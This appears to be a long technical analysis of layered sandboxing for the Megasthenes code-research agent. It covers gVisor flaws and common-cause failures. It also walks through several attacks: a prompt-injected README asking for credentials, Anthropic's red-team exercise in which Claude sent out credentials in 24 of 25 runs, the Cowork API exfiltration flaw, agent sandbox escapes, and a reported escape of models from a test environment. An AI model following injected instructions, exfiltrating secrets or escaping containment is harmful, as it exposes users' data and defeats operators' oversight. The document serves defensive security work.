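The remaining flaw from 2025 was in runsc, the program that starts gVisor. It briefly ran with privileges similar to root's, which let ordinary users read restricted files. gVisor's need for privileges during setup is itself a small risk, though setup doesn't involve the untrusted repository.

The record supports the claim that an attacker normally needs two flaws, though mistakes in file handling can be exceptions. It also shows that an ordinary program in a container can compromise the Sentry itself, so operators have to install gVisor updates as promptly as kernel updates.

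### Attacks that gVisor doesn't stop

gVisor intercepts system calls, but between calls a program runs directly on the processor. It can therefore attempt a side-channel attack such as Spectre, which infers another program's secrets from traces its work leaves in the processor. gVisor's developers say that they can offer little defence here, and that operators should keep the host's kernel and the processor's firmware up to date. Some kernel flaws don't require a system call either. The developers mention one called POPSS, which an attacker could trigger simply by running code on the processor, and which affected the Xen virtual machine system as well as ordinary kernels.

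gVisor also can't protect a container that starts without it. A flaw in containerd, a program that manages containers, could cause this, and so could an operator who forgets to select runsc. The container would work normally with the host's kernel, and nobody might notice. The kernel's log gives an easy way to check. Under gVisor, a program that asks for it receives invented messages such as "Searching for needles in stacks".

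gVisor relies on the host's resource limits to stop a program from using up the processor or memory, and nilenso leaves those limits to the operator. gVisor's developers generally don't treat it as a vulnerability if a program can crash only its own sandbox. Such a crash could still be a nuisance for Megasthenes, because one hostile repository might stop the worker for every user.

Finally, an attacker inside the sandbox can use whatever the operator has put there. If the container can reach a flawed network service on the host, the attacker may not need to break gVisor. The worker's clones are also inside the sandbox, so an attacker who takes over the worker while it processes Alice's repository can read Bob's as well. gVisor's developers advise running different customers' programs in different sandboxes, which for Megasthenes would mean a separate worker for each customer.

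## Do four layers amount to four independent defences?

"A mistake in one layer should not immediately become host access," nilenso writes about its stack. This seems largely correct, but it is a weaker claim than saying that an attacker must defeat all four layers. According to gVisor, a common principle at Google is that a system should have two layers which "require different compromises to be broken". By that standard, the number of separate layers in Megasthenes depends on what the attacker already controls and on which kernel enforces each layer.

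### A README that asks for a credentials file

Suppose the README in Alice's repository tells the agent to read the operator's cloud credentials from a file in a home directory on the host and send them to an outside address. A well-trained model would probably ignore this, but assume it doesn't.

Anthropic has seen Claude Code carry out almost the same request. In a planned exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving it a prompt that hid the request among ordinary set-up steps. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier had nothing suspicious to catch, and the same instructions in a README would probably succeed much less often. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic work in such a case.

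In Megasthenes, the model outputs a tool call for the file. The worker rejects the call because the path leads outside the worktree. If this check has a bug, the tool runs but can't find the file, because its bubblewrap view contains no home directory. If the check works and bubblewrap is broken, the tool never starts. The worker's container also has its own file tree, and the operator has no reason to mount a home directory there.

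The attacker can't get the file sent away either, because none of the model's listed tools sends data to an address that the model chooses. The seccomp filter therefore has no system call to block, and gVisor's kernel makes no difference because the attacker hasn't tried to exploit a kernel. Any one of the four layers could fail without the attacker getting the credentials.

Files already in the sandbox, such as Bob's clone, have less protection. The container doesn't hide them, so only the path check and perhaps the view protect them. nilenso's documentation says that file reads run "in isolation", as searches do, but that could mean only that they happen inside the container. If the worker opens files in its own process instead of starting a confined program, bubblewrap doesn't restrict the read.

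### A compromised search tool and a compromised worker

Suppose the README is harmless, but another file in the repository exploits a flaw in ripgrep. The attacker can then bypass the application's checks, but the view still hides the credentials file and the filter still blocks the attacker from opening a socket.

If only the seccomp filter fails, the empty network namespace still keeps the code offline. If only bubblewrap fails, the code can read Bob's clone and the worker's settings and print them as search results for Alice, who could be the attacker. A single failure can therefore expose another user's code, though not the host.

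An attacker who takes over the worker also bypasses the path checks and the tools' filter and view, so only the container with gVisor still protects the host's credentials. The attacker can read every clone in the sandbox and send it out over the worker's network connection.

The table shows what each attacker gains when one layer fails and the others work. For gVisor, "fails" means the operator started the container with an ordinary runtime by mistake.

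| Layer that fails | Misled model | Compromised search tool | Compromised worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The worktree, through its normal tools | The files in its view | Every clone in the sandbox, and the network |
| Checks in the application | Nothing more, if bubblewrap confines every tool | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| seccomp filter | Nothing more | Sockets that lead nowhere | Nothing more |
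| bubblewrap and namespaces | Nothing more | Other users' clones and the worker's settings | Nothing more |
| gVisor | Nothing more | System calls to the host's kernel, except those the filter refuses | System calls to the host's kernel, without the tools' filter |

### Which kernel enforces the inner layers?

The table assumes that one layer can fail without affecting the others. For seccomp, namespaces and gVisor, that is doubtful.

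gVisor's security introduction lists namespaces among the features that the Sentry implements itself. Its compatibility table for 64-bit ARM processors covers the system calls that the worker's inner layers need. The Sentry fully supports `seccomp`, `mount` and `pivot_root`, which changes a process's root directory, and supports all but a few options of `clone` and `unshare`, which create namespaces. The missing options include two kinds of namespace, neither of which is in nilenso's list of namespaces for the tools.

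In a July 2024 version of gVisor's *seccomp.go*, gVisor applies a sandboxed program's seccomp filters itself, without involving the host's kernel. It stores a list of filters for each of the program's threads. Before the Sentry carries out a system call, it runs these filters on the call's number and arguments and applies the strictest result, as Linux does. That version didn't support the "log" and "notify" actions and killed the thread instead, so a developer who wanted to record ripgrep's calls for an allowlist would have had to do it outside gVisor.

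nilenso doesn't discuss any of this, so applying it to Megasthenes is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The worker runs under gVisor and sets up the filters and views from there, so the Sentry must enforce them. A tool's filter and its view are then just records in the Sentry's memory. An attacker who could run code in the Sentry, as the flaw published in October 2026 allowed, could presumably ignore or change both. The attacker could also get onto the network. gVisor warned in 2020 that a compromised Sentry can write packets of its own through the socket that Netstack uses, and no filter on ripgrep would prevent that.

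One flaw in the Sentry could therefore remove the seccomp filter, the namespaces and half of what gVisor provides. The other half, the second sandbox around the Sentry, would remain because the host's kernel enforces it. But that sandbox confines the Sentry as a whole, so it protects the host and not Bob. The gVisor project describes the same limit on Kubernetes, where several containers can share one Sentry. A flaw in the Sentry could let one container break into the others but not escape the group.

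gVisor's 2020 post describes a compromised Sentry as "much more restricted than a non-compromised regular container". That was before directfs let the Sentry open files itself, so the difference is probably smaller now.

The inner layers also protect the Sentry. The Sentry runs a tool's filter before it handles a call, so the tool can't use a refused call to reach a flaw in the code that handles that call. According to *CVE-2023-7258* (2024), an attacker needed root in the sandbox and permission to mount volumes to exploit the mount flaw that could crash gVisor, and a tool that bubblewrap starts without privileges has neither. The example filter for ripgrep refuses only two calls, so it protects little of the Sentry. An allowlist would protect far more, which is another reason to prefer one.

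Anthropic distinguishes Claude Cowork's protections by what enforces them. Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them work from outside the machine's own kernel, so they would still work if an agent became root inside it. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal because it relies mostly on the outer two.

Megasthenes has few outer protections besides the sandbox around the Sentry, but an operator can add one. The gVisor project recommends applying network rules to the container from outside, where the sandbox can't change them. LangWatch's agent Langy, which also runs git, has such rules, and according to *How Langy is Isolated*, they block private network addresses whatever the agent's worker tries. A rule that let the Megasthenes worker reach only its code host would probably be the most useful addition, because it would still apply if an attacker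 took over the worker or the Sentry.

### Red Hat's test of two sandboxes

Red Hat argues that agents need two kinds of sandbox, one to control what they do and another to protect the host's kernel. It tested the argument with OpenShell and Kata Containers. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox, restricts an agent's files with Landlock and its system calls with seccomp, and sends its network traffic through a proxy that allows only listed destinations. Kata Containers runs containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

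Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) describes a test of three copies of the same coding agent, one in OpenShell, one in Kata, and one in OpenShell inside Kata. One attack used a command to try to send the agent's environment variables to a listening server. Red Hat assumed that a prompt injection had already worked, so it ran the command directly, without the model. The other attack used the Copy Fail kernel flaw to alter a harmless marker file. Red Hat then started a new container from the same image on the same machine to check whether the change was visible there.

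| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out environment variables | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Altering a file that another container sees | Failed | Succeeded | Failed |

Landlock, seccomp and the no_new_privs setting were all active when Copy Fail succeeded in OpenShell. None of them helped, because they all rely on the kernel that had the flaw. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several defences at once. Red Hat says a kernel flaw might also let an attacker corrupt OpenShell's proxy, which runs on the same kernel as the agent.

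Red Hat sometimes reads too much into the results. It labels the successful Copy Fail attack "host compromised", but the test showed a change reaching another container, not control of the host. The sandbox provider Daytona (2026) reported that the flaw could have had the same effect between its customers, but it saw no escape to the host in its own tests. Red Hat also says that blocking the relevant type of socket with seccomp would break encryption libraries, but Docker did block it by default, so a stricter filter might have changed the result.

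The Kata result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Copy Fail had no effect inside the virtual machine because Kata's way of sharing files gave it nothing to alter. The test therefore doesn't show how well the virtual machine would contain an attacker who had taken over the kernel inside it.

Red Hat accurately describes its layers as complementary, not redundant, so even the agent with both sandboxes had only one effective barrier against each attack. OpenShell stopped the leak and Kata stopped Copy Fail. The results with a single sandbox show that neither would have stopped the other attack. Megasthenes's layers are partly redundant. The seccomp filter and the network namespace both keep a compromised tool off the network, but only the view hides Bob's clone from it.

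Red Hat has started to build the idea into its products. Its *Beyond container boundaries* announced OpenShell as a developer preview in version 3.5 of OpenShift AI, the company's platform for running AI systems.

### What a common cause does to the odds

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each of the four layers fails against an attack with probability 0.1, and that the failures are independent. The probability that all four fail is

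0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Now add a common cause, with probability 0.01, that defeats seccomp, namespaces and gVisor together. These three layers all fail if the common cause occurs, or if it doesn't occur and each of them fails by itself:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01099.

The attack must also get past the application's checks, so the total is 0.1 × 0.01099, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the original figure. The common cause is a tenth as likely as the failure of any one layer, but it accounts for about 91% of the risk.

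If the harm is access to the host, the common cause would have to be a complete escape from gVisor, or a flaw in the host's kernel on a machine that isn't running gVisor. A flaw in the Sentry alone would not be enough. The same model can help identify which improvements are worth making.

| Change to the stack | Probability that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00110 |
| Halve the separate failure rates of seccomp, namespaces and gVisor | 0.00101 |
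| Add a fifth layer that the common cause also defeats | 0.00101 |
| Halve the probability of the common cause | 0.00060 |
| Add a fifth layer that the common cause doesn't affect | 0.00011 |

Another restriction inside gVisor would thus add very little, while a network rule outside it could add a lot.

The attacker's starting point matters even more. A compromised tool has already passed the application's checks, which raises the figure to about 0.011. For a compromised worker, only gVisor is left, and the figure is about 0.11. An exploit that works against one version of the stack will also probably work against every operator who runs that version, so the outcome of an attack isn't really random.

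### Layers that go missing

A layer that isn't running fails with probability 1. Operators can easily miss this because the remaining layers can still block the same actions. For example, if the worker doesn't install the seccomp filter, a tool's attempt to connect still fails in the empty network namespace.

Several products, including Anthropic's Claude Code, keep running by default despite such a loss. OpenShell also runs if Landlock isn't available in the kernel, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema*.

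| Product | What may be missing | Default behaviour | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The whole sandbox | Warns and runs commands without it | Treats it as an error |
| OpenShell | Landlock's file restrictions | Warns and continues without them | Aborts start-up |
| Langy on a customer's own machines | gVisor | Uses the ordinary runtime | Refuses to start |
| Megasthenes | All four layers, if the application doesn't turn on sandbox mode | Runs the tools on the host | Turn on sandbox mode |

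LangWatch said in an earlier version of its documentation that Langy required gVisor by default and would wait if a customer's machines didn't have it. Operators had to change two settings to run without it. LangWatch has since reversed the default so that Langy "starts on any cluster", though its own cloud service always uses gVisor. The change is understandable, because software that won't start loses customers, but operators who don't read the documentation now get the weaker default.

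OpenShell's tolerance has also hidden bugs. A flaw fixed in April 2026 had silently dropped all Landlock restrictions in the default mode (OpenShell, 2026). An earlier bug had the same effect if a single path in the policy didn't exist. The default mode now skips the missing path and applies the other rules, while the strict setting stops the sandbox from starting.

With Megasthenes, the operator installs gVisor separately. nilenso's instructions include checks that runsc is registered with Docker and that the worker responds. Neither check shows that the worker's container uses gVisor, so the operator should also read the kernel's log from inside the container. Docker won't start a container if the specified runtime is missing, so the more likely mistake is starting the container without specifying gVisor.

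That mistake could also disable bubblewrap, because an ordinary Docker container normally can't create the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. nilenso's documentation doesn't specify whether the worker would then run tools anyway. If it did, one forgotten option would have removed two layers. Otherwise no tools would run, and the operator would notice almost immediately.

Adding a layer can even stop another from working. LangWatch once used Linux firewall rules to control Langy's outgoing traffic, but the rules didn't work under gVisor, which supports only part of that firewall system. LangWatch replaced them with a proxy, which a program can bypass by connecting directly. If the operator has allowed encrypted web traffic to leave the sandbox, LangWatch records these direct connections but doesn't block them. Red Hat found that its two sandboxes didn't interfere with each other, but LangWatch's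 experience suggests testing every combination.

The best safeguard is probably a start-up test that attempts forbidden actions from inside a tool's sandbox and stops the worker from accepting requests if any of them succeeds. It could try to read a marker file outside the worktree and to create a socket. Since the layers overlap, the test should also check why an attempt failed. If a tool requests a socket and gets "permission denied", that suggests the filter is working, but "network unreachable" when it tries to connect means the filter let it create one.

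LangWatch had a test of this kind. Each Langy worker ran a small control server, and Langy would not start a worker whose server accepted requests without a password. LangWatch later replaced the server with a private pipe, which is better still because other workers have nothing to connect to.

A start-up test can't detect a layer that disappears later. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes such a case. Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP (the network messages that ping uses) when it created a sandbox's network, but not when it rebuilt the network after Docker's background service restarted. A sandbox that survived the restart could then send ICMP messages to any host. Megasthenes would need to repeat its tests after every restart, and preferably on a schedule too.

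### The parts a team builds itself

Anthropic draws a different lesson from its own products: "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". It found virtual machines, seccomp and gVisor dependable, but a proxy it had written let files out. Well-resourced attackers had been testing seccomp and gVisor long before AI agents existed, so Anthropic focused its review of claude.ai's sandbox on the newer parts around them.

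This is one company's experience, and Anthropic published it five months before gVisor's October flaw. By "dependable", Anthropic can only mean that it knows of no failure. Widely used components fail too, as the runc flaws show. But the eight flaws Commey found in ZTAC, a new system by a careful author, fit Anthropic's lesson well.

In Megasthenes, nilenso wrote all of the application's checks. The other layers use established software, but somebody has to choose which system calls the filter blocks and which directories bubblewrap mounts, and the worker has to apply those choices every time it starts a tool. A bug in the worker could weaken the checks, the filter and the filesystem view together, and updating gVisor would not fix it. An operator with one day for security work should probably use it to read the worker's code, which is much shorter than a kernel.

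## What can still go wrong when every layer holds?

The four layers restrict which files a tool can open, which system calls it can make and what it can connect to. They don't control what the model concludes from the files it reads, or what people and programs outside the sandbox do with its output. An attacker can therefore still do some harm through channels that the operator left open on purpose.

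### Wrong answers

Suppose Alice asks an agent whether a small open-source library is safe to use at work. The library contains a false comment that an outside firm has audited its password code. If the model repeats the claim, Alice may install the library. No layer would block this, because the tools read a permitted file and returned its real contents. The comment doesn't need to contain instructions, so a model that resisted every prompt injection could still repeat the claim.

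Citations are the main defence. Kini, an engineer at nilenso, describes how Megasthenes backs its answers with exact file names and line numbers. Alice can easily check a claim such as "the tests start a temporary database" by opening the file. But a citation to the false comment would also give the correct file and line, and some findings have no line to cite. To check that the library never contacts a server, Alice would have to repeat the search, and a stranger can hide code from that search with an ignore file.

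According to nilenso's *our open source projects*, Megasthenes also includes an evaluation system in which a language model judges the answers, so that developers can track quality over time. This should reveal a general decline, for instance after a change of model. It is less likely to catch a single hostile repository, because the false comment may mislead the judge as it did the first model. Nobody seems to have published how often such tricks work on code-research agents.

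A wrong answer can do more damage when a program reads it. Megasthenes is a library, so the "user" may be a coding agent checking how a dependency works before it edits something. Anthropic notes that an agent that reads the untrusted material and passes on only structured facts shields the main agent from the raw text. But it also warns that if the main agent trusts those facts more than it would a tool's output, an attacker who misleads the first agent gains influence over the second, which may have far more powerful tools. The safe rule is to trust an answer from Megasthenes no more than the repository it describes.

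False claims can also outlast a conversation. An application can save a Megasthenes session and restore it later, including a model's summary of the older messages. If an injected instruction gets into that summary, it comes back whenever somebody resumes the session. Anthropic expects such persistence to become a bigger problem as agents keep more memory between sessions. Starting a fresh session is an easy precaution for an important question.

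### Secrets in the repository

Private repositories often contain secrets that somebody committed by mistake. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose them. It lists files that commonly hold secrets, such as `.env` files, private keys and package manager configuration files, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

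Leaving secrets out of the worktree is not enough when the agent can also read git history. A password that a developer deleted three years ago is still in the old commits, and a tool that searches them can return it. The owner has to revoke the password, which is the right response to any committed secret.

Even with the tools' network off, such a secret can leave Megasthenes through several channels.

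| Channel | What it can carry | Who receives it | How the operator can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | The question and the tool results so far | The model's provider | Choose the provider carefully, and remove recognisable keys from tool results |
| The answer | Anything the model has read | The user, or a program acting for the user | Check that the user may read the repository |
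| The log | Messages and errors, printed on the console by default | Anyone who can read the application's logs | Supply a custom logger or turn logging off |
| Traces, if the operator connects a tracing system | Arguments and results of tool calls | The tracing service | Run the service locally and delete old traces |
| The worker's own network connection | Anything in the sandbox, if an attacker has taken over the worker | The code host, or any server if no rule limits the connection | Enforce a network rule outside the container |

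Every question sends data through the first channel, to the model's provider, even when there is no attacker. Each request normally includes the conversation so far, so a password that turns up in the first round is sent again in the second. Megasthenes works with models through Anthropic, Google or OpenRouter. OpenRouter forwards requests to many companies' models, so two companies may handle the code when an operator uses it. An operator whose code must stay on its own machines would need to run the model there too, which isn't among the options nilenso lists.

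A filter between the worker and the model could remove anything that looks like a key. Commey's broker missed secrets that the agent had encoded or split up, but this filter would check the text before the model could alter it. It would still miss a password with no recognisable format.

Whether the answer itself is a leak depends on who reads it. If Alice already has access to the whole repository, an answer that includes one of its passwords reveals nothing she couldn't have looked up. A leak becomes possible when an application uses one access token for many people. nilenso lets the application supply a token for each private repository, but only the application, not the worker, can check whether Alice should see what that token gives access to.

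An outside attacker has to get text into the private repository and see the application's answers. Getting text in may be easy, because private projects often include other people's code. Seeing the answers is harder, unless the application posts them somewhere public. An application that displays answers as web pages should refuse to load images from outside addresses, since the request for an image can carry data to another server.

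### Destinations on the allowlist

Claude Cowork can connect only to approved domains, but these include Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. Willison (2026), in *14th January 2026*, highlighted a report from the security company PromptArmor that a user's files could be sent out through that API. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), the flaw had first come to light in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic's advice at the time was to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files, which is hard to do with a product made for working on people's files.

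Anthropic later described what appears to be the same flaw. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder. The proxy that enforced the allowlist checked the upload's destination and let it through because the address was Anthropic's. The files ended up in the attacker's account even though the virtual machine had worked perfectly.

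The fix was to check whose request it was as well as where it was going. Anthropic gives each virtual machine its own session token, and a new proxy lets a request reach the API only if it carries that token, so an upload with anyone else's key now fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. An attacker with full control of the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy, so it probably works better against a misled model than against a compromised system.

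Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to do anything the domain lets a visitor do. For the worker in Megasthenes, the obvious entry is the code host, where the attacker may also have an account. The download-only credential proxy suggested earlier for private clones would make that access harder to abuse, much as the session token did for Cowork.

The component that attaches credentials can fail too. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let an agent kit approved by a developer send that developer's real API key to an attacker. Version 0.55.0 fixed the flaw.

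#### Anthropic's test with stolen credentials

In Anthropic's red-team exercise, a prompt from a tricked employee led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker didn't need an approved destination. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

Either a network rule or a file restriction would have stopped it, but the file restriction seems stronger. A network rule works only if every approved destination is harmless, which wasn't true in Cowork, whereas Claude can't send a file it can't read to any destination. Megasthenes has both controls for the host's credentials, but it can't use the file restriction for the repository itself because the agent's job is to read it.

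When the researchers shared the prompt from the exercise on Slack, somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. The team added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An operator who pastes a hostile README from the traces into a bug tracker also risks exposing other agents to it.

#### Approved servers that pass data on

Vercel, a cloud company, sells a sandbox that runs code in microVMs and puts the firewall on the host, where the code can't modify it. The company's reasoning, as Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, is that isolation without control over outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences", and that every permitted destination is part of the boundary.

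Like Claude Code's proxy, Vercel's firewall normally checks the host name at the start of a connection and doesn't decrypt the rest. Vercel's product documentation, *Sandbox firewall*, says this check can miss a request's real destination, because one server may host many sites and some servers will pass a request to a different site from the one named at the start. If a policy lists permitted address ranges but no domains, the sandbox can also look up any name on the internet, and a program can send data out in those lookups. A network rule for the Megasthenes worker should therefore restrict lookups as well as connections.

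In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a further gap. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an approved server could pass data to an unapproved one because of how it handled digital certificates. The sandbox communicated only with the approved server, so the traffic looked normal. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. As of 13 October, Vercel had no fix and, according to AIR, didn't yet know how it would make one.

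Operators often overlook services they run themselves, such as a local store of software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through an internal service in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is strong evidence that any service a sandbox can reach is part of its boundary.

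The search tools in Megasthenes avoid all these problems because they have no approved destinations. The worker is more exposed. Vercel lets an operator change a running sandbox's network policy, for example to allow a download and then cut off all traffic. A Megasthenes worker that serves many users can't be cut off this way because someone may request a new clone at any moment. A worker that served only one repository could lose network access permanently once the clone finished.

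#### Leaks that look like normal use

Anthropic points out that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this takes time and misses some attacks. The inspection can use a small, fast model.

Isolation can make detection harder still. Companies often install software to monitor every process on employees' computers, and some asked Anthropic why theirs couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork. The virtual machine that contained Claude also blocked the monitoring software. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. gVisor probably has a similar effect, because monitoring software on the host records the Sentry's system calls instead of those made by git and ripgrep.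 That makes Megasthenes's optional traces more valuable, despite the data they hold.

### Files that other programs run later

Writable mounts are most dangerous with coding agents, which can't work without them. For example, an editor outside the sandbox may load the project's settings or start the project's copy of Python. If an agent has changed either one, the editor may run the attacker's command with the developer's full access.

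*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026), written for the security company Pillar, describes seven findings of this and related kinds. They concern the AI code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity.

| Product | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The editor's Python extension ran a copy of Python that the agent had modified | Fixed |
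| Cursor | The sandbox recognised git's data by the usual directory name, so the agent could supply git settings elsewhere | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Settings in the project defined commands that ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had written into the project | Google lowered its rating as hard to exploit |
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything it didn't forbid, and the list of forbidden features had gaps | Google lowered its rating as hard to exploit |
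| Codex | The agent could run a git command without approval because its name looked harmless, whatever its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a reward for a high-severity finding |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox | Fixed |

Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. That describes the first four rows well, but the other three look more like gaps in a list, an unchecked argument and an exposed service. Pillar sells software that watches for these handoffs, so it has a commercial reason to stress them. But the vendors fixed five of the seven flaws, and Google accepted the other two as valid. The pattern also appeared in Commey's test, where all eight attacks that planted files succeeded against the command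 sandbox.

Google lowered the ratings because an attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. That may be uncommon for a developer who works mostly on familiar projects, but it is routine for anyone who uses an agent to examine strangers' code.

Cohen and colleagues recommend running these helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent and asking for approval when an agent changes a file that can start a program. Another option is to collect the agent's changes in a separate layer that the user can inspect before applying them. Cowork lets the user choose how much access Claude has to a folder, including a mode in which Claude can write files but not delete them. That mode limits accidental damage but doesn't protect against planted files.

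Megasthenes can avoid most of the problem because its agent doesn't need to write anything, and the read-only mounts that nilenso describes block writes even from a compromised ripgrep. The clones are also inside the worker's container, where no editor on the host will open them.

An untrusted repository may contain a harmful settings file, and a read-only mount doesn't make that file safe. The file does nothing while ripgrep searches it as text, but it could become dangerous if the operator keeps the clones in a folder shared with the host and a developer opens one in an editor. A compromised worker could also alter a clone, since it needs write access to the clones. Both risks are good reasons to keep the clones in the container and delete them when a session ends.

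The agent's answer is the one thing that always leaves the sandbox, and someone may act on it. If Alice asks how to build the project and the answer includes an installation command, that command may be copied from the stranger's README. If she runs it in her own terminal, it runs outside all four layers.

### Processor time, memory and disk

An attacker can also exhaust the machine's resources without touching any secrets. A repository with enormous files could do the same by accident. ripgrep's default search method is fairly robust because its running time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, whatever the pattern. Searching git's history is riskier because it may require comparing every version of every file.

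A timeout is the simplest limit. Megasthenes requires the application to set one for requests to the worker, and nilenso's example allows two minutes. With the 20 rounds in the same documentation, one question could still occupy the worker for 40 minutes, or longer if the model requests several tools in a round. The application can set a lower number of rounds for a particular question or cancel a question while it is running.

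It isn't clear from nilenso's documentation whether the worker stops a tool when the client stops waiting for it. If it doesn't, abandoned searches could accumulate as the model starts new ones. An operator can find out by setting a very short timeout and checking whether a search continues after the timeout.

Rounds also cost money, because the model's provider charges for text. By default, Megasthenes is configured for a model that can take in 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. If a misled model filled that space in the first round and kept it full through round 20, one question could send about 4 million tokens to the provider.

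A timeout doesn't limit how much memory or processor time a tool uses before the time runs out. Linux can limit both with control groups, or cgroups, which track the total use of a group of processes and enforce a limit on it. A limit on each process wouldn't be enough, because a program could evade it by starting more processes. Docker creates a cgroup for each container, and the operator sets the limits when starting the container.

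Anthropic's deployment guide includes an example of a restricted container for an agent, with values for most of these limits.

| Resource | Anthropic's example | What happens at the limit | In Megasthenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2 GB | The kernel kills something in the container | Left to the operator |
| Processor time | Two processors | The programs have to wait, so they run more slowly | Left to the operator |
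| Number of processes | 100 | The container can't start another process | Not mentioned |
| Temporary files | 100 MB | Writing fails | nilenso mentions storage limits but gives no figures |

These numbers are for an agent with a single workspace, so a worker that serves many users will need more. Under gVisor, the host counts the processes and threads that gVisor creates, and their number may differ from the number visible inside the sandbox. The operator should test a process limit before relying on it.

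A repository that is small to download can take up an enormous amount of disk space when cloned, because git stores identical content only once but writes it out again for every file that contains it. Checking the download size therefore isn't enough, and a size limit has to apply to the place where the worker keeps its clones. nilenso provides a function that deletes all cloned repositories, which frees the space but also removes clones that other users need.

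Limits on the container protect the host, but Alice's repository can still affect Bob. If one search uses all the container's memory, the host's kernel may kill the Sentry, and every user's questions would then fail. The worker could set smaller limits for each tool, because Linux lets a program cap the memory, processor time and file sizes of the programs it starts. gVisor's kernel would have to enforce those caps, so they need testing. Running a separate worker for each customer is again simpler.

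## What does the stack cost, and when is another design better?

Running a separate worker for each customer uses more memory, and every layer adds some delay to each tool call. nilenso says the delay from sending every call through the worker is small compared with the model's response time, but gives no figures. Nobody seems to have published measurements of the four layers together. An operator can still make a rough estimate from measurements of the parts, although those measurements come from different machines and gVisor versions.

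### Where the time goes

Suppose Alice's question leads to a text search. If the client and the worker run on the same machine, the request between them is probably the fastest step. Building the tool's view and starting ripgrep in it take longer, and the Sentry must then handle every system call ripgrep makes.

*EffGen* (2026) reports the time taken by a similar start-up step. Its sandbox starts Python in a new user namespace for every call, and a program that only printed a greeting took a median of 28.1 milliseconds over 20 runs. Python itself probably accounts for much of this time. In *AgentLens* (2026), tool calls that mainly ran Python took a median of 40.7 milliseconds, while those that mainly ran grep, an older search program, took 2.9 milliseconds.

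EffGen's sandbox doesn't use gVisor. In Megasthenes, gVisor's Sentry has to create the process and its namespaces, which probably takes longer. Starting many tools at once can add further delay. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes this slowdown in the training of coding agents, where the kernel had to set up many sandboxes in parallel.

### Why many small files are the hard case

According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, the sandbox adds no overhead to calculation or to access to memory the program already has, since neither involves the Sentry. Each system call does add overhead, so the slowdown is greatest for programs that make many calls and do little work in between.

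Searching a repository takes many system calls. To search 10,000 small files, ripgrep has to open, read and close each one, which takes at least 30,000 system calls. Searching one large file with the same amount of text would take far fewer. Bogomolov similarly contrasts compiling a project, which involves many file operations, with encoding video, which needs few system calls.

Early versions of gVisor were very slow at accessing files. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, tested it on a server with two eight-core 2.4 GHz Intel processors. Opening and closing a file held in the host's memory took 518 microseconds under gVisor, 216 times as long as the 2.4 microseconds in an ordinary container. At that rate, 10,000 files would take about 5.2 seconds instead of 0.02. Reading small files was 11 times slower.

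Those figures are now out of date. In 2019 the Sentry had to go through the Gofer to open each file, and directfs has since removed that step. In gVisor's own tests from 2023, directfs made a call that looks up a file's details more than twice as fast, and cut the time for several realistic workloads by 12%. Systrap has also replaced gVisor's slow default method of intercepting system calls. Most graphs in the *Performance Guide* still show the old method on a version of Debian from 2017.

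Where the files are stored also affects speed. Google Cloud explains that gVisor caches files in the container's own file system aggressively because nothing outside the container can change them. If the operator shares a directory from the host, gVisor has to check on every access whether a file has changed. Keeping the clones inside the worker's container is therefore likely to be faster as well as safer.

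### More recent measurements

In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) compared gVisor with Docker, Kata Containers and Firecracker, Amazon's software for running microVMs. They averaged five runs of each test on a server with an eight-core 3.2 GHz Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory.

| Test | Docker | gVisor | Kata Containers | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a container | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.91 s | 2.42 s |
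| Checking for prime numbers, events per second | 368 | 367 | 367 | 184 |

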